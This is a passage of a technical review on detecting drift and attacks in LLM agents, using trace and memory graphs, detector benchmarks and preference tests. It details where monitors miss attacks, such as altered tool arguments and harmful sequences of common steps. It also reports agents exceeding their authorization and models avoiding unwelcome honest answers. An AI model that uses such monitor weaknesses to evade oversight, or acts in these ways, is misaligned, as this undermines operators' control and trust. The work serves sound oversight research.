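La Fond, Neville and Gallagher (2016), in *Size-Consistent Statistics for Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Networks*, prove that measures that keep growing with the number of edges cause both kinds of error. A large enough normal graph will always raise an alarm. If normal graphs vary enough in size, the alarm limits become so wide that real changes fall inside them. Their alternative, probability mass shift, first converts each count to a share of the total. It then compares

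(p₁/p̄₁ − p₂/p̄₂)²

averaged over pairs of nodes, where p₁ and p₂ are a pair's shares in the two graphs and p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average shares of the linked pairs. In the example, the shares are 50%, 30% and 20% in both weeks, so the result is zero. The measure covers only nodes that appear in both graphs, so the analyst has to check separately for new tools.

La Fond and colleagues classify DeltaCon as consistent too, because its value settles as more of a fixed underlying network is observed. They warn that it settles slowly, since one unobserved connecting edge can change many paths. But an agent keeps adding to its memory, so the memory isn't a sample from a fixed network.

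Tracking many measures creates false alarms of its own. If an operator checks 20 independent measures every day and each has a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one alarm on a normal day is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18

or five or six days a month. Measures from the same graph are usually correlated, which lowers this figure somewhat. The operator could bring the daily rate back to about 1% by allowing each measure a rate of only 0.05%. But it takes a long record to find a limit that normal behaviour crosses once in 2,000 days, so it is more practical to choose two or three measures in advance.

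Even a 1% false-alarm rate for the whole monitor is hard to confirm. After n normal periods without an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence (Şenol, 2026, *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*). This upper limit is 22% after 12 periods, and it takes about 300 periods to bring it below 1%.

### New tasks, new models and compressed memories

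*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a change in a deployed system can come from its users' prompts, the model, the retrieval system or the tools. Any of these can change an agent's graphs, but only some would count as drift.

Suppose the debugging assistant queries the production database directly in 2% of login tasks and 10% of payments tasks. In May, 80% of its tasks are login tasks and the rest are payments tasks, so the overall rate is 3.6%. In June, the tasks are split evenly, and the rate rises to 6%. The edge from reading a bug report to querying the database becomes much heavier, but the assistant is no more likely to break the rule on either kind of task. The analyst can see this by weighting June's rate for each kind of task by May's mix, which gives 3.6% again. The same correction works for every edge in a trace graph, provided both months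 contain enough tasks of each kind.

A model update can change everything at once, as the spread of graph sizes in Liu and colleagues' coding runs suggests. To separate the update from changes in memory, an operator needs saved copies of both:

| | May's memory | June's memory |
|---|---|---|
| May's model | Baseline | Effect of memory |
| June's model | Effect of the update | Both effects |

Each copy does the same tasks in a test environment and writes nothing to the live store. Otherwise a copy could find its own earlier answers in memory and skip most of the work. The comparison is impossible if the provider has withdrawn the old model, so the operator should run the baseline before an update is due.

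Memory compaction, where software replaces old notes with summaries, causes a sudden jump in the memory graph. Replacing ten fully linked notes with one summary removes nine nodes and at least 45 edges without the agent doing anything. The analyst can measure the jump by comparing the graphs from just before and just after compaction, and then start a new baseline. The jump still matters because compaction can delete important instructions, such as one that kept the agent out of a database. Running the same tasks with the memory store from before and after compaction would show whether the agent's behaviour changed.

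Identical copies also differ from run to run, so the operator has to measure this variation. For example, ten runs with May's memory and ten with June's give 20 trace graphs. The analyst subtracts the average distance within the two groups from the average distance between them, then shuffles the labels "May" and "June" thousands of times to see how often the shuffled labels give a difference at least as large. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* uses a simpler check, recording each argument of a tool call over five baseline runs before judging whether a biased memory changed it.

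The baseline may also need to allow for learning. Helm and colleagues simulated a group of five agents that answered questions about a changing environment and learned new answers from one another. They repeatedly asked the agents the same questions and tracked how the answers changed. Agents that kept their old answers fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than guessing. When agents did learn, limits based on an early period raised repeated false alarms. Limits recalculated from recent behaviour avoided most of these, but a moving baseline can also hide a slow, harmful change. For a single assistant, an operator could keep a fixed baseline for tasks whose correct handling should never change, such as those covered by the database rule, and let the baseline move for the rest.

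### Evidence from agents

The best-known proposal for tracking an agent over time is the Agent Stability Index from *Agent Drift*. It combines twelve measures, none of which needs a graph:

ASI = 0.30 C + 0.25 T + 0.25 I + 0.20 B

C averages three measures of how consistent the responses are. T covers which tools the agent uses, in what order and with what arguments. I covers coordination between agents, and B covers response length, errors and human intervention. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. An alarm goes off when the index falls below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

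These weights can hide a serious change. If an agent's use of tools changed completely and everything else stayed the same, T would fall from 1 to 0 and the index from 1 to 0.75, which is not below the limit. A quarter of the index measures coordination between agents, so that part doesn't apply to a single assistant.

In the paper's main result, task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifted ones. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, so they depend on the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence of how often real agents drift. The comparison is also partly circular. Drifted systems needed about three times as many human interventions, but human intervention is one of the twelve measures used to classify a system as drifted.

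Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, use real conversations. Their approach, structural communication coherence, treats each prompt, the response and the next prompt as one unit. One measure, closure, asks whether what one turn returns is what the next turn receives. It should catch software that cuts off a retrieved note before the model reads it. The other measures how much a message helps to predict what comes back:

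contribution = 1 − H(next | previous, message) / H(next | previous)

H is uncertainty in bits. If the model's next response has 2 bits of uncertainty given its previous response, and 1.5 bits given both that response and the user's prompt, the prompt's contribution is 1 − 1.5/2, or 0.25. If this figure fell over several weeks, the model might be following its instructions less closely, though its users might also have started sending vaguer ones.

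When Hafez and colleagues replaced the middle message with one from another turn, the measured contribution fell by 87% to 92%. So the measure responds to a complete mismatch, but gradual drift would be much harder to see. Many conversations were also too short to give a clear reading. Only 25 of the 58 conversations between a person and a model gave one for the model's messages, and all 58 came from the same person. The logs stored each message once, as both the output of one turn and the input of the next, so there were no faults for the closure measure to find. Hafez and colleagues state that they did not test detection against any labelled change, and they report no false-alarm rate or detection delay.

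Şenol's experiments do have known change points, but they do not use graphs. Models answered questions about things such as warehouse stock over 100 turns, and the questions became harder or easier at scheduled turns. In the clearest test, the model received a correct summary of the situation at every turn, so its accuracy changed mainly because of the schedule. A detector developed on one model and applied to two others caught only 6 of 18 changes in one and 1 of 18 in the other. A version revised afterwards did better, catching 14 of 18 with Llama-3 70B, but it also raised alarms in 3 of 12 dialogues where the difficulty stayed constant.

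Those detectors needed the right answers, which an operator usually doesn't have. Şenol also tried measuring whether a response contradicts itself, which doesn't require the right answers. With this measure, the revised detector caught between 5 and 8 of 18 changes, depending on the model.

Another result from the same study is a problem for any index that treats stability as a sign of health. When GPT-4o-mini had to rely on the full conversation instead of the summary, its accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08. Over the same turns, the text similarity of its repeated responses to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Agreement between the final answers in those responses did fall, from 0.79 to 0.64, but slowly and long after most of the accuracy was lost. An agent that has fully adopted a bad workaround might also look stable if the index compares only the wording of its responses.

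The tests used fairly weak models, but part of the difficulty is statistical and applies to any model. For a detector that averages accuracy over the last W turns in m parallel conversations, Şenol derives the smallest drop it can reliably detect:

δ ≥ (z₁₋α σ₀ + z_β σ₁) / √(mW)

Here α is the false-alarm rate, β the chance of detecting the drop, z the matching values from the normal distribution, and σ₀ and σ₁ the standard deviations of a single answer before and after the drop. If accuracy starts at 80%, W is 20, α is 5% and β is 80%, the smallest drop detectable from one conversation is about 24 percentage points. It falls to 10 points with six conversations and 5 with eighteen. These figures are for a single check, and detecting the same drops with repeated checks takes more conversations.

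The same reasoning applies to a rate in a trace graph, such as how often the assistant goes from reading a report to querying the database. Combining sessions, or running several copies on the same tasks, should reveal smaller changes than watching one session at a time. This requires the sessions to be reasonably independent, which they are not if they all retrieve the same bad note.

No published study seems to have tested a graph distance, module preservation or network change-point detection on a real agent that drifted at a known time. Data for such a test is starting to appear. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) marks the first action in a run that exceeds the agent's authorization, and keeps a test case only if at least two of eight runs drift. Three language models judged a sample of 600 such runs and classed 85.4% of the first violations as steps that advanced the task, with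 no sign of a competing error. If those judgments are right, many violations will look like ordinary progress in a trace graph unless its nodes record what the agent was allowed to do.

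## Detecting abnormal runs: what the graph adds to size and content

Researchers still have few agent runs labelled as drifted, but they have thousands labelled as failed or attacked. They can use these to compare detectors that use a graph with detectors that use simpler information, such as the length of the run or the text of its tool calls. Failures and attacks are only a stand-in for drift, since an agent can fail a hard task while behaving normally, and a drifted agent may still finish its tasks.

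### Predicting failure from run size and dependencies

*GRADE* tests whether dependency edges help predict which runs fail. It uses 3,114 runs from six collections: two of database tasks (tau-bench and tau2-bench), three of software repair (SWE-agent, SWE-Gym and OpenHands) and one of web browsing.

The simpler model uses only run size, measured by the numbers of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. Two of these four counts add no information, because the number of agents never varies within a collection and every step is either a tool call or a decision. In three collections, tool calls and decisions are also equally common, so the model uses only the length of the run. The second model adds the four length-adjusted dependency measures described earlier, such as the number of edges per step. Both models are logistic regressions, which score a run's risk of failure by multiplying each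 measure by a fitted weight and adding up the results.

These are the AUROCs on runs held back from training. The last three columns all include run size, and the last two are controls:

| Collection | Runs | Run size only | With recovered dependencies | With rewired dependencies | With full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench | 660 | 0.619 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.618 |
| SWE-agent | 600 | 0.628 | 0.713 | 0.710 | 0.595 |
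| SWE-Gym | 376 | 0.663 | 0.804 | 0.811 | 0.828 |
| OpenHands | 600 | 0.698 | 0.695 | 0.693 | 0.698 |
| tau2-bench | 278 | 0.722 | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.716 |
| Web browsing | 600 | 0.765 | 0.756 | 0.761 | 0.754 |

The recovered dependencies improved prediction in the first three collections and made it slightly worse in the others, where run size was already a better predictor and the dependencies sometimes only gave the same information. On OpenHands, for example, dependencies alone scored 0.694 and run size alone scored 0.698.

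The three gains are fragile. SWE-agent's 600 runs come from only 35 tasks, so most tasks appeared in both the training and the test data. When the paper put all runs of a task in either the training or the test data, SWE-agent's gain of 0.085 became a loss of 0.011. With the same check, tau-bench's gain fell from 0.046 to 0.028. The check cannot be applied to SWE-Gym, which has one run per task.

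Much of the benefit also disappeared when the baseline model could count reads, writes and the different files or records a run touched. The gains fell to 0.018 on tau-bench, 0.065 on SWE-agent and 0.012 on SWE-Gym. An analyst can get these counts from a log without working out which steps relied on which.

### SWE-Gym: a gain from an empty graph

The largest gain is on SWE-Gym, from 0.663 to 0.804. The full-history graph scored higher, at 0.828, even though it encodes only the number of steps, which the simpler model already had.

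This happens because logistic regression, given only the run length n, can learn only that risk rises with n or that it falls. The full-history measures also supply 1 − 1/n, which lets the model fit a curve.

Suppose runs of 5 and 80 steps fail, one because the agent gave up early and the other because it got lost, while runs of 20 and 30 steps succeed. Ranking the runs by length puts the 80-step failure above both successes and the 5-step failure below both, so the AUROC is 0.5. Now score each run by

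n + 400/n

Both failures score 85 and the successes score 40 and about 43, so the AUROC is 1. The improvement came entirely from using run length better.

The recovered dependencies may have helped in the same way, because dividing a measure by n also introduces 1/n. When *GRADE* added 1/n and log n to the simpler model, the gain on SWE-Gym fell from 0.142 to −0.006. Whether the dependencies raise or lower the score also depends on the choice of model. A model that fits flexible curves reached 0.832 from run size alone, and adding the dependencies lowered its score by 0.020. Adding them to boosted decision trees, another flexible method, raised the score by 0.039.

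On tau-bench, the gain remained after the extra terms were added, at 0.046, or 0.028 with tasks kept apart. This is the study's best evidence that dependencies add information beyond run size, but it is weak because the range of plausible values includes zero after accounting for chance in which 165 tasks were included.

### Rewiring the dependencies

Even if the graph improves on run size, the gain could come from how many dependencies each step has rather than which steps they lead to. To separate the two, *GRADE* compares the recovered graph with a rewired one that keeps the number of earlier steps each step relies on but changes which steps they are. Biologists' rewiring tests keep every node's degree, but this one lets the number of later steps that rely on each step vary.

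The flight booking gives a small example. Matching identifiers produced the edges 1→4, 2→4, 4→5 and 5→6. One possible rewiring is 1→4, 3→4, 2→5 and 3→6, in which step 4 still relies on two earlier steps and steps 5 and 6 on one each:

| Measure, divided by the six steps | Recovered | Rewired |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edges | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Longest chain | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Most later steps relying on one step | 0.17 | 0.33 |
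| Most earlier steps one step relies on | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The paper preregistered its predictions before computing the results. The first was that the recovered graph would score higher than the rewired one. The recovered graph scored higher in three collections and lower in three, with an average difference of −0.0003. Its largest lead was 0.011, on tau-bench, where about 9% of 200 rewired versions scored at least as high. After correction for testing six collections, none showed a reliable difference.

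The second prediction was that, in most collections, the recovered graph would beat a simple chain by more than 0.02. In such a chain, each step relies only on the one before. The graph beat the chain by that margin in two of the six collections. The chain did better in three others, although building it requires no information about what the agent read or wrote.

The paper draws only a limited conclusion from this null result. Two of the four measures cannot change under the rewiring, as the table shows, so only the other two could have revealed a difference. The edges come from rules of thumb about shared files and records, and most of the runs are short. Different measures, a different model or better records of what each step used might still reveal a difference.

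The test also could not have produced a significant result in five collections, because it used only 25 rewired versions there. The smallest possible p-value was 1/26, or about 0.038, and the correction for six tests required less than about 0.008. But the recovered graph never led by more than 0.003 in those collections, so more rewired versions would probably not have changed the conclusion.

The graph looks more useful when it is compared with a weaker control. On tau-bench, the recovered dependencies beat randomly placed edges by 0.051 but the degree-matched version by only 0.011. On the same collection, a graph neural network, which updates each node's description using its neighbours, gained 0.031 from the recovered dependencies and lost 0.015 with randomly placed ones. Across two such networks and six collections, the recovered dependencies did better than random edges in 11 of 12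 comparisons. However, the random edges matched only the total number of edges in each run, so the networks may have been responding to how many earlier steps each step relied on. Some active-module methods in biology seemed to have a similar weakness.

### Applying a detector to a different collection

An operator will often want to use a detector on an agent or task that was not in its training data. To test this, *GRADE* trained on five collections and predicted failures in the sixth:

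| Collection held out | Run size | Dependencies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench | 0.436 | 0.563 | 0.553 |
| SWE-agent | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.691 |
| SWE-Gym | 0.359 | 0.573 | 0.590 |
| OpenHands | 0.699 | 0.594 | 0.696 |
| tau2-bench | 0.723 | 0.626 | 0.663 |
| Web browsing | 0.766 | 0.663 | 0.643 |

On tau-bench and SWE-Gym, run size did worse than guessing because its relation to failure was the reverse of what the model had learned from other collections. With logistic regression, the dependency measures stayed above 0.5 in every collection, which is the most encouraging result in the study. However, the dependency measures alone fell below 0.5 in two collections with boosted trees and in four with flexible curves. They also did clearly worse than run size on the last three collections in the table.

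The exact links seemed to matter more here. The recovered graph beat the rewired one by 0.028 on average and by 0.109 on SWE-Gym, although the rewired graph did better in two collections. But the training data for the SWE-Gym test included two other collections of coding runs. Without them, the recovered graph's AUROC on SWE-Gym dropped to 0.343, below the rewired graph's average of 0.379. Removing them also left less training data, so the drop does not prove that dependencies fail to carry over between kinds of task. Still, a detector trained on coding runs needs a new test before anyone uses it on another kind of task, such as booking flights.

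More complex graph models did not outperform the simple measures on average. Three graph neural networks roughly matched them when training and test runs came from the same collection, with average AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.71 against 0.72. On held-out collections, all three averaged below the simple measures' 0.639, and one scored 0.234 on web browsing.

### Attacks that change the text of a call

Failure may depend on many things a trace does not show, such as how hard the task was. An attack leaves more direct evidence in the trace. Zavrak tested detectors on 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions covering 80 tasks. In the attacked sessions, someone had altered what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool sent back, or both.

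One set of detectors saw only metadata: the name of each tool, the length of its response and a number computed from the arguments that hides their meaning. The other saw embeddings of the arguments and responses. A graph neural network gave these AUROCs:

| Information about each call | Test tasks not in training | Tasks shared with training |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Text | 0.891 | 0.992 |

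The second column of scores is inflated by task leakage. Suppose the data contain 40 attacked sessions of one calendar task and two normal ones. A detector that recognises the calendar tools can label every such session as attacked and nearly always be right, without learning anything about attacks. Its score will be high if the same task appears in the test data and will fall if it does not. *ReCast* (2026), a study of how to trace failures to their source, avoids this by keeping all runs with the same question and reference answer on the same side of the train-test split.

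If an assistant does the same ten jobs every week, a detector may reasonably learn what each one normally looks like. But the detector's score on those jobs doesn't show how well it will work on a new one.

Using the graph with the text was little better than using the text alone. A neural network that ignored the edges scored 0.896 on unseen tasks, while three graph networks scored 0.891, 0.902 and 0.917. Boosted decision trees scored highest, at 0.975, using the average and maximum of each embedding dimension across a session's calls. These summaries discard the order of the calls and the links between them.

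The 0.975 score may overstate how well the method detects attacks. All the attacked sessions came from one language model, GLM-4-Flash, while the normal ones came from eight, so a detector could have partly learned to recognise that model's writing. Zavrak found that metadata could not identify the model but did not check whether the text could. On a second data set, with short sessions and subtler attacks, the best tree method scored 0.784 and the graph network 0.762.

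The comparison is also a limited test of structure, because the attacks mostly did not change the sequence of tools and the rule for data-flow edges was crude. An agent that drifts by adopting a new workaround would change its sequence of calls, and metadata might then be more useful. Small changes in text, such as a wrong payment address in a call's arguments, can also be hard to catch. When an attacker altered only the arguments, the graph network found 37% of the attacked sessions in one test, compared with 87% when the responses changed as well.

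### Detectors that rely on structure

The best case for graph structure comes from agents that follow a fairly fixed procedure. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns such a procedure from normal traces. One of the paper's test agents takes a patient's symptoms, looks up keywords, maps them to medical departments and fetches a checklist from each department.

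TraceAegis first assigns each tool to a level based on when the agent normally calls it. Tools on the same level can appear in any order, so it doesn't matter whether the agent contacts orthopaedics or psychiatry first. It then splits each trace into short units that pass down through the levels, and a language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs. For example, knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new trace if it contains a unit that has never occurred before, or a familiar unit under the wrong conditions, as when a patient with foot pain is sent to the ear, nose and throat department.

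The comparison was with the same language models judging traces without this structure. The score was F1, which combines the share of abnormal traces found with the share of alarms that were correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector:

| Language model | Clinic: model alone | Clinic: TraceAegis | Purchasing: model alone | Purchasing: TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
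| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |

The other three models tested also improved on both agents. When Liu, Ruan and colleagues removed the levels but kept the conditions, the clinic scores fell to 0.499 and 0.756, lower than the models scored alone. Without the levels, rules for separate departments got mixed together. The structure clearly helped, although part of the benefit came from organising the text into rules that a language model could check.

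TraceAegis builds its rules from past normal traces, but this comparison doesn't include a simpler baseline, a plain list of the tool sequences in those traces. Such a list might catch many of the out-of-order cases. It would miss cases where the sequence was familiar but the symptoms didn't match. TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 caught 148 of the 150 cases of this kind, compared with 113 for DeepSeek-V3 alone.

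In a test at a technology company, the detector also caught 132 of 140 traces that an internal team had deliberately disturbed. In one, the agent wrote its report before verifying its findings. That kind of error resembles procedural drift, and the text of each call might look normal. An open-ended coding assistant would be harder to monitor this way because it constantly produces new sequences.

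He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, face the same difficulty with teams of agents. Their graph has agents and tools as nodes, and messages and tool calls as edges. Language models check the nodes and edges for suspicious content, and the software compares each path through the graph with a library of known attack paths. The researchers considered treating any unexpected path as an attack but rejected this because it would cause too many false alarms.

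SentinelAgent detected the staged attacks in case studies of an email assistant and Microsoft's Magentic-One system. The paper reports no detection rate and no comparison with another detector, so it cannot show what the graph added. In the email case, the attacks followed the same paths as legitimate work, and telling them apart required the content of the messages and the tool arguments.

*Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger comparison. Its debugger merges past runs into one graph with a node for each distinct action, and stores what the agent observed between two actions on the edge between them. Each run also has its own node, linked to the actions it contains. Before the agent carries out its next action, a graph neural network predicts whether that action is a particular kind of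 mistake, such as repeating an action or attempting something before its preconditions hold.

Across four simulated environments and three agents, the debugger had the highest accuracy in 10 of 12 cases. It averaged 73%, compared with about 67% for a BERT language model fine-tuned to classify the text and 68% for a much simpler method based on word counts. Language models asked to judge the actions did far worse, though these were older models such as GPT-4o. In two of the environments, replacing the text embeddings on the action nodes with arbitrary labels lowered average accuracy only from 76.1% to 74.7%, so knowing which actions had occurred together was evidently useful even without a description of the actions.

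However, the main ablations did not rewire the edges, so they do not show how much the exact sequence mattered. Treating the edges as undirected reduced performance by only 0.4 percentage points. Warnings from the debugger raised the share of tasks the agents completed by an average of 14.69%, but warnings from much less accurate detectors also helped, so some of the benefit probably came from making the agent reconsider.

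*Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (Li, Bei et al., 2026) uses a graph for a different task, finding which agent in a failed team made which kind of error. Its AFANet model has a node for each turn in the conversation and links consecutive turns and turns by the same agent. The model has about 65,000 parameters and processes a test set in around a second, compared with over three minutes for a seven-billion-parameter language model.

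AFANet averaged 24.8 out of 100 over 12 F1 scores on two benchmarks. The strongest language model, fine-tuned for the task, averaged 26.5 in an earlier study but 18.2 when Li and colleagues trained and tested it themselves. OpenAI's o3, without fine-tuning, averaged 20.2. All these scores are low, partly because most of the measures require the right type of error and some also require the right agent.

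Removing all the edges lowered AFANet's average from 24.8 to 22.8, so most of its performance came from the descriptions of individual turns. Its design would also lose much of its purpose with a single assistant, because the rule that links turns by the same agent would join every pair of turns and recreate the full-history graph.

*GRADE* found that structure helped modestly with a related problem, locating the faulty step in 126 failed runs from the Who&When benchmark. Faults tend to come early, so a simple baseline ranks steps by position. It put the faulty step in its top three 52% of the time. A model using eight measures of execution, such as how active each agent was and how control passed between agents, did so 61% of the time. Its improvement over the baseline in identifying the exact step was less reliable, and a flexible curve based on position alone did better on that task.

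### A warning from system logs

Computer security researchers have worked on a similar problem for longer. Intrusion detectors often turn a computer's log into a graph of processes, files and network connections, with system calls as the edges. Many learn only from normal activity and flag anything unusual. An operator watching for drift would probably have to do the same, because they would lack labelled examples. *GRADE* tried to find structural anomalies without labels, but the results were weak and varied between detectors.

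Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, rebuilt eight leading detectors of this kind within a single framework. A simple neural network called Velox matched or beat them on five of seven data sets from DARPA, the US defence research agency. As Bilot and Pasquier (2025) explain in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Velox takes the text attached to the two ends of each edge, such as a file path and a command, and predicts which system call joined them. A poor prediction suggests that the edge is unusual.

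Velox uses the graph's edges one at a time, without the wider pattern of links. Orthrus, which two of the same researchers helped to build, adds a graph neural network that combines information from neighbouring nodes. On a data set with three attacks, both detected all three with high precision, but Velox used much less time and memory.

For a coding agent, the equivalent would be to predict the type of each tool call from the file it touched and the step before it. This would be a sensible baseline for any detector that uses the full trace graph. It would catch an assistant that suddenly sends its settings file to an outside address, but might miss a harmful sequence in which each step is common.

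The same research shows how evaluation can make a complex method look better than it is. Some earlier studies labelled everything within two links of an attack as malicious, which produced thousands of malicious nodes, whereas a manual check found between 41 and 123. Bilot and Pasquier also criticise studies that tune only their own detector, or that report a single run of a method whose results vary widely. They doubt their own benchmarks too, because the normal activity is synthetic and the attacks are unusually conspicuous.

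### How many alarms would be real

A detector can have an excellent AUROC and still be of little use if bad runs are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 is bad, and a detector catches 90% of bad runs and raises false alarms on 5% of normal ones. In 100,000 runs:

- 100 are bad, and the detector catches 90 of them;
- 99,900 are normal, and it raises an alarm on 4,995 of them.

The share of alarms that are real is

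90 / (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%

An operator would read about 56 flagged traces for each bad one. Catching every bad run would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 2.0%, so reducing false alarms matters much more. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

Benchmarks hide this problem because they contain so many bad runs. About 86% of the sessions in Zavrak's main data set were attacked, and half of the traces in TraceAegis's clinic test appear to have been abnormal. The last two columns below are calculated from the detectors' published results:

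| Detector | Bad runs caught | False-alarm rate | Real alarms, benchmark mix | Real alarms, 1 bad run in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on text | 92.7% | 7.1% | 99% | 1.3% |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3, clinic | 96.3% | 3.3% | 97% | 2.8% |

One remedy is to send every alarm to a second check that takes more computation, such as replaying the run. If the second check also caught 90% of bad runs and wrongly confirmed 5% of normal ones, and its errors were unrelated to the first detector's, 81 real alarms and about 250 false ones would remain, so about a quarter of the remaining alarms would be real. Two detectors that read the same trace would probably make some of the same mistakes, which would lower that fraction.

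Because drift lasts, the operator can also count alarms across an agent's runs. Suppose each agent does 20 runs a week, and one agent in 1,000 has drifted in a way that affects all its runs. With the same detector, a normal agent would set off one alarm a week on average and the drifted agent about 18. If the operator investigates only agents with at least six alarms, about three in four of those investigated will have drifted. This again assumes that false alarms are independent. One harmless habit, such as an unusual way of naming files, could set off the detector in all of an agent's runs, so the operator should check whether the alarms have the same cause before counting them as separate evidence.

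## What the graphs can say about an agent's priorities

A detector can flag a run as unusual without showing what the agent favours. A priority is a stable tendency to favour one goal over another when the agent could pursue either. Most of an agent's ordinary work is weak evidence of its priorities, because someone else chose the work.

### Frequency and preference

If 60% of the debugging assistant's tool calls go to testing, "run test" will be a hub in its trace graph, and the largest module in its memory will probably be about tests. An assistant with no preference for testing would produce the same graphs if 60% of its assigned work was testing.

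Even a mismatch between the two percentages may not mean much. If a testing task takes seven calls and any other task takes two, 30% of the tasks produce 60% of the calls:

(0.3 × 7) / (0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 2) = 0.6

The available tools also affect what an assistant does. If its documentation tool keeps failing, it will write less documentation. An assistant may also run the tests after every edit only because an old note recommends it, and a note about testing can be a hub just because it is old or generic.

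A more direct test is to offer the assistant matched choices. Each time, it picks between two tasks that are about equally long and difficult, and its instructions allow either. Say it gets 20 choices between improving tests and improving documentation, and picks tests 16 times. With no preference, the chance of 16 or more would be

(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 0.6%

where the five terms count the ways to pick tests 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 times. This is a one-sided figure, so the analyst must have predicted testing in advance. An analyst who checks ten candidate priorities, none of them real, has about a 6% chance of seeing at least one reach 16. Twenty choices are also too few to detect a mild preference, because an agent that picks tests 60% of the time would reach 16 only about one time in 20.

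The order of the options can produce the same result. In one test in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), six of 20 models had a strong position bias, equivalent to picking one position at least 76% of the time when the options were equally attractive. If "improve tests" always came in the favoured position, a model with a 76% bias would have a nearly 50% chance of picking it at least 16 times in 20.

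*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) deals with this by showing every pair of options in both orders, in four wordings and with random labels. The scenario around the options also needs to vary, because *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found that some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points when only the scenario changed. If the agent has memory, each choice should also start from the same saved copy of its memory, so that earlier choices don't affect later ones.

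### Agents without a task

Researchers can also remove the effect of assigned work by giving agents no task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents a memory store, a way to message a human operator and a prompt saying they could do what they wanted. Each of six models did three runs of ten cycles. After each cycle, the software restarted the agent with its full history and a note it had written to itself.

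Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent set itself a project. One o3 agent started with ant colonies, devised a search algorithm based on them, wrote code for it and then looked for bugs. In four, the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini agent, for example, predicted its own first action in the next cycle and got it wrong. In the other seven, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature. The counts below are averages per run:

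| Model | Patterns in its three runs | Memory operations | Notes at the end | Messages to operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Projects (3) | 34.7 | 20.7 | 2.3 |
| o3 | Projects (3) | 20.3 | 10.7 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Philosophy (3) | 38.7 | 31.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Experiments (2), philosophy (1) | 30.7 | 23.3 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Philosophy (2), experiments (1) | 32.0 | 14.7 | 5.3 |
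| Grok 4 | One of each | 16.0 | 5.7 | 2.0 |

Three models followed the same pattern in all their runs. Randomly assigning the 18 labels would produce this consistency in three or more models only about 1% of the time. But the labels come from a qualitative reading of the runs, and Szeider doesn't report having a second reader check them. Most of the models also ran at settings that allow little randomness, which makes three similar runs weaker evidence. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", which probably encouraged some subjects over others. Szeider thinks the patterns most likely reflect training data and model design, not self-awareness.

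Counting how often the models used memory would not have revealed the patterns. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 used memory about equally often but in completely different ways. GPT-5 and o3 used it similarly, though at very different rates. A trace graph with one node per tool would have only about six nodes.

A graph with notes as nodes could show more if its edges recorded which earlier notes the agent had read before writing a new one. The o3 agent's project would then appear as a long chain from ant colonies to debugging. An agent that kept changing the subject would leave several short chains. Edges from the operator's replies would help separate subjects the agent raised from those the operator introduced. The smallest stores, with about six notes, would still be too small to support any claim about modules.

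What an agent does with free time also depends on its tools. When Wang and colleagues invited 20 models to write about anything they liked, a language model labelled 84% of the 400 essays "contemplative". When the models had a command line and web search, their activities varied more. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. An analyst who saw only the essays might have concluded that all the models liked philosophy.

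### Consistent choices and what they mean

Wang and colleagues' main experiments come closer to matched choices, because the models had to start on whichever task they picked. When offered a short and a double-length version of the same task, most models chose the short one more often for tedious work, such as converting temperatures, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, on average picking them over less awkward but otherwise similar questions only about one time in seven.

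An assistant that puts off tedious documentation may not have learned to do so from its work, since a fresh copy of the same model might do the same. The analyst should therefore give the same choices to a copy with an empty memory, and treat only a difference between the two as evidence of an acquired priority.

Even consistent choices may not reflect anything that drives behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities, and fitted a ranking to each model's answers. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then did writing tasks after being told that a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if their entry won a competition. Blind judges preferred the entry written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable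 from chance. Urging the model to do well raised the figure to 76.8%, so the judges could detect better work.

This is good evidence that a model's ranking of outcomes does not work as an incentive. That matters less for detecting drift, because the operator mostly cares which option the agent picks, and an agent could reliably pick the wrong option without trying harder for it. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but did not clearly predict how well they performed.

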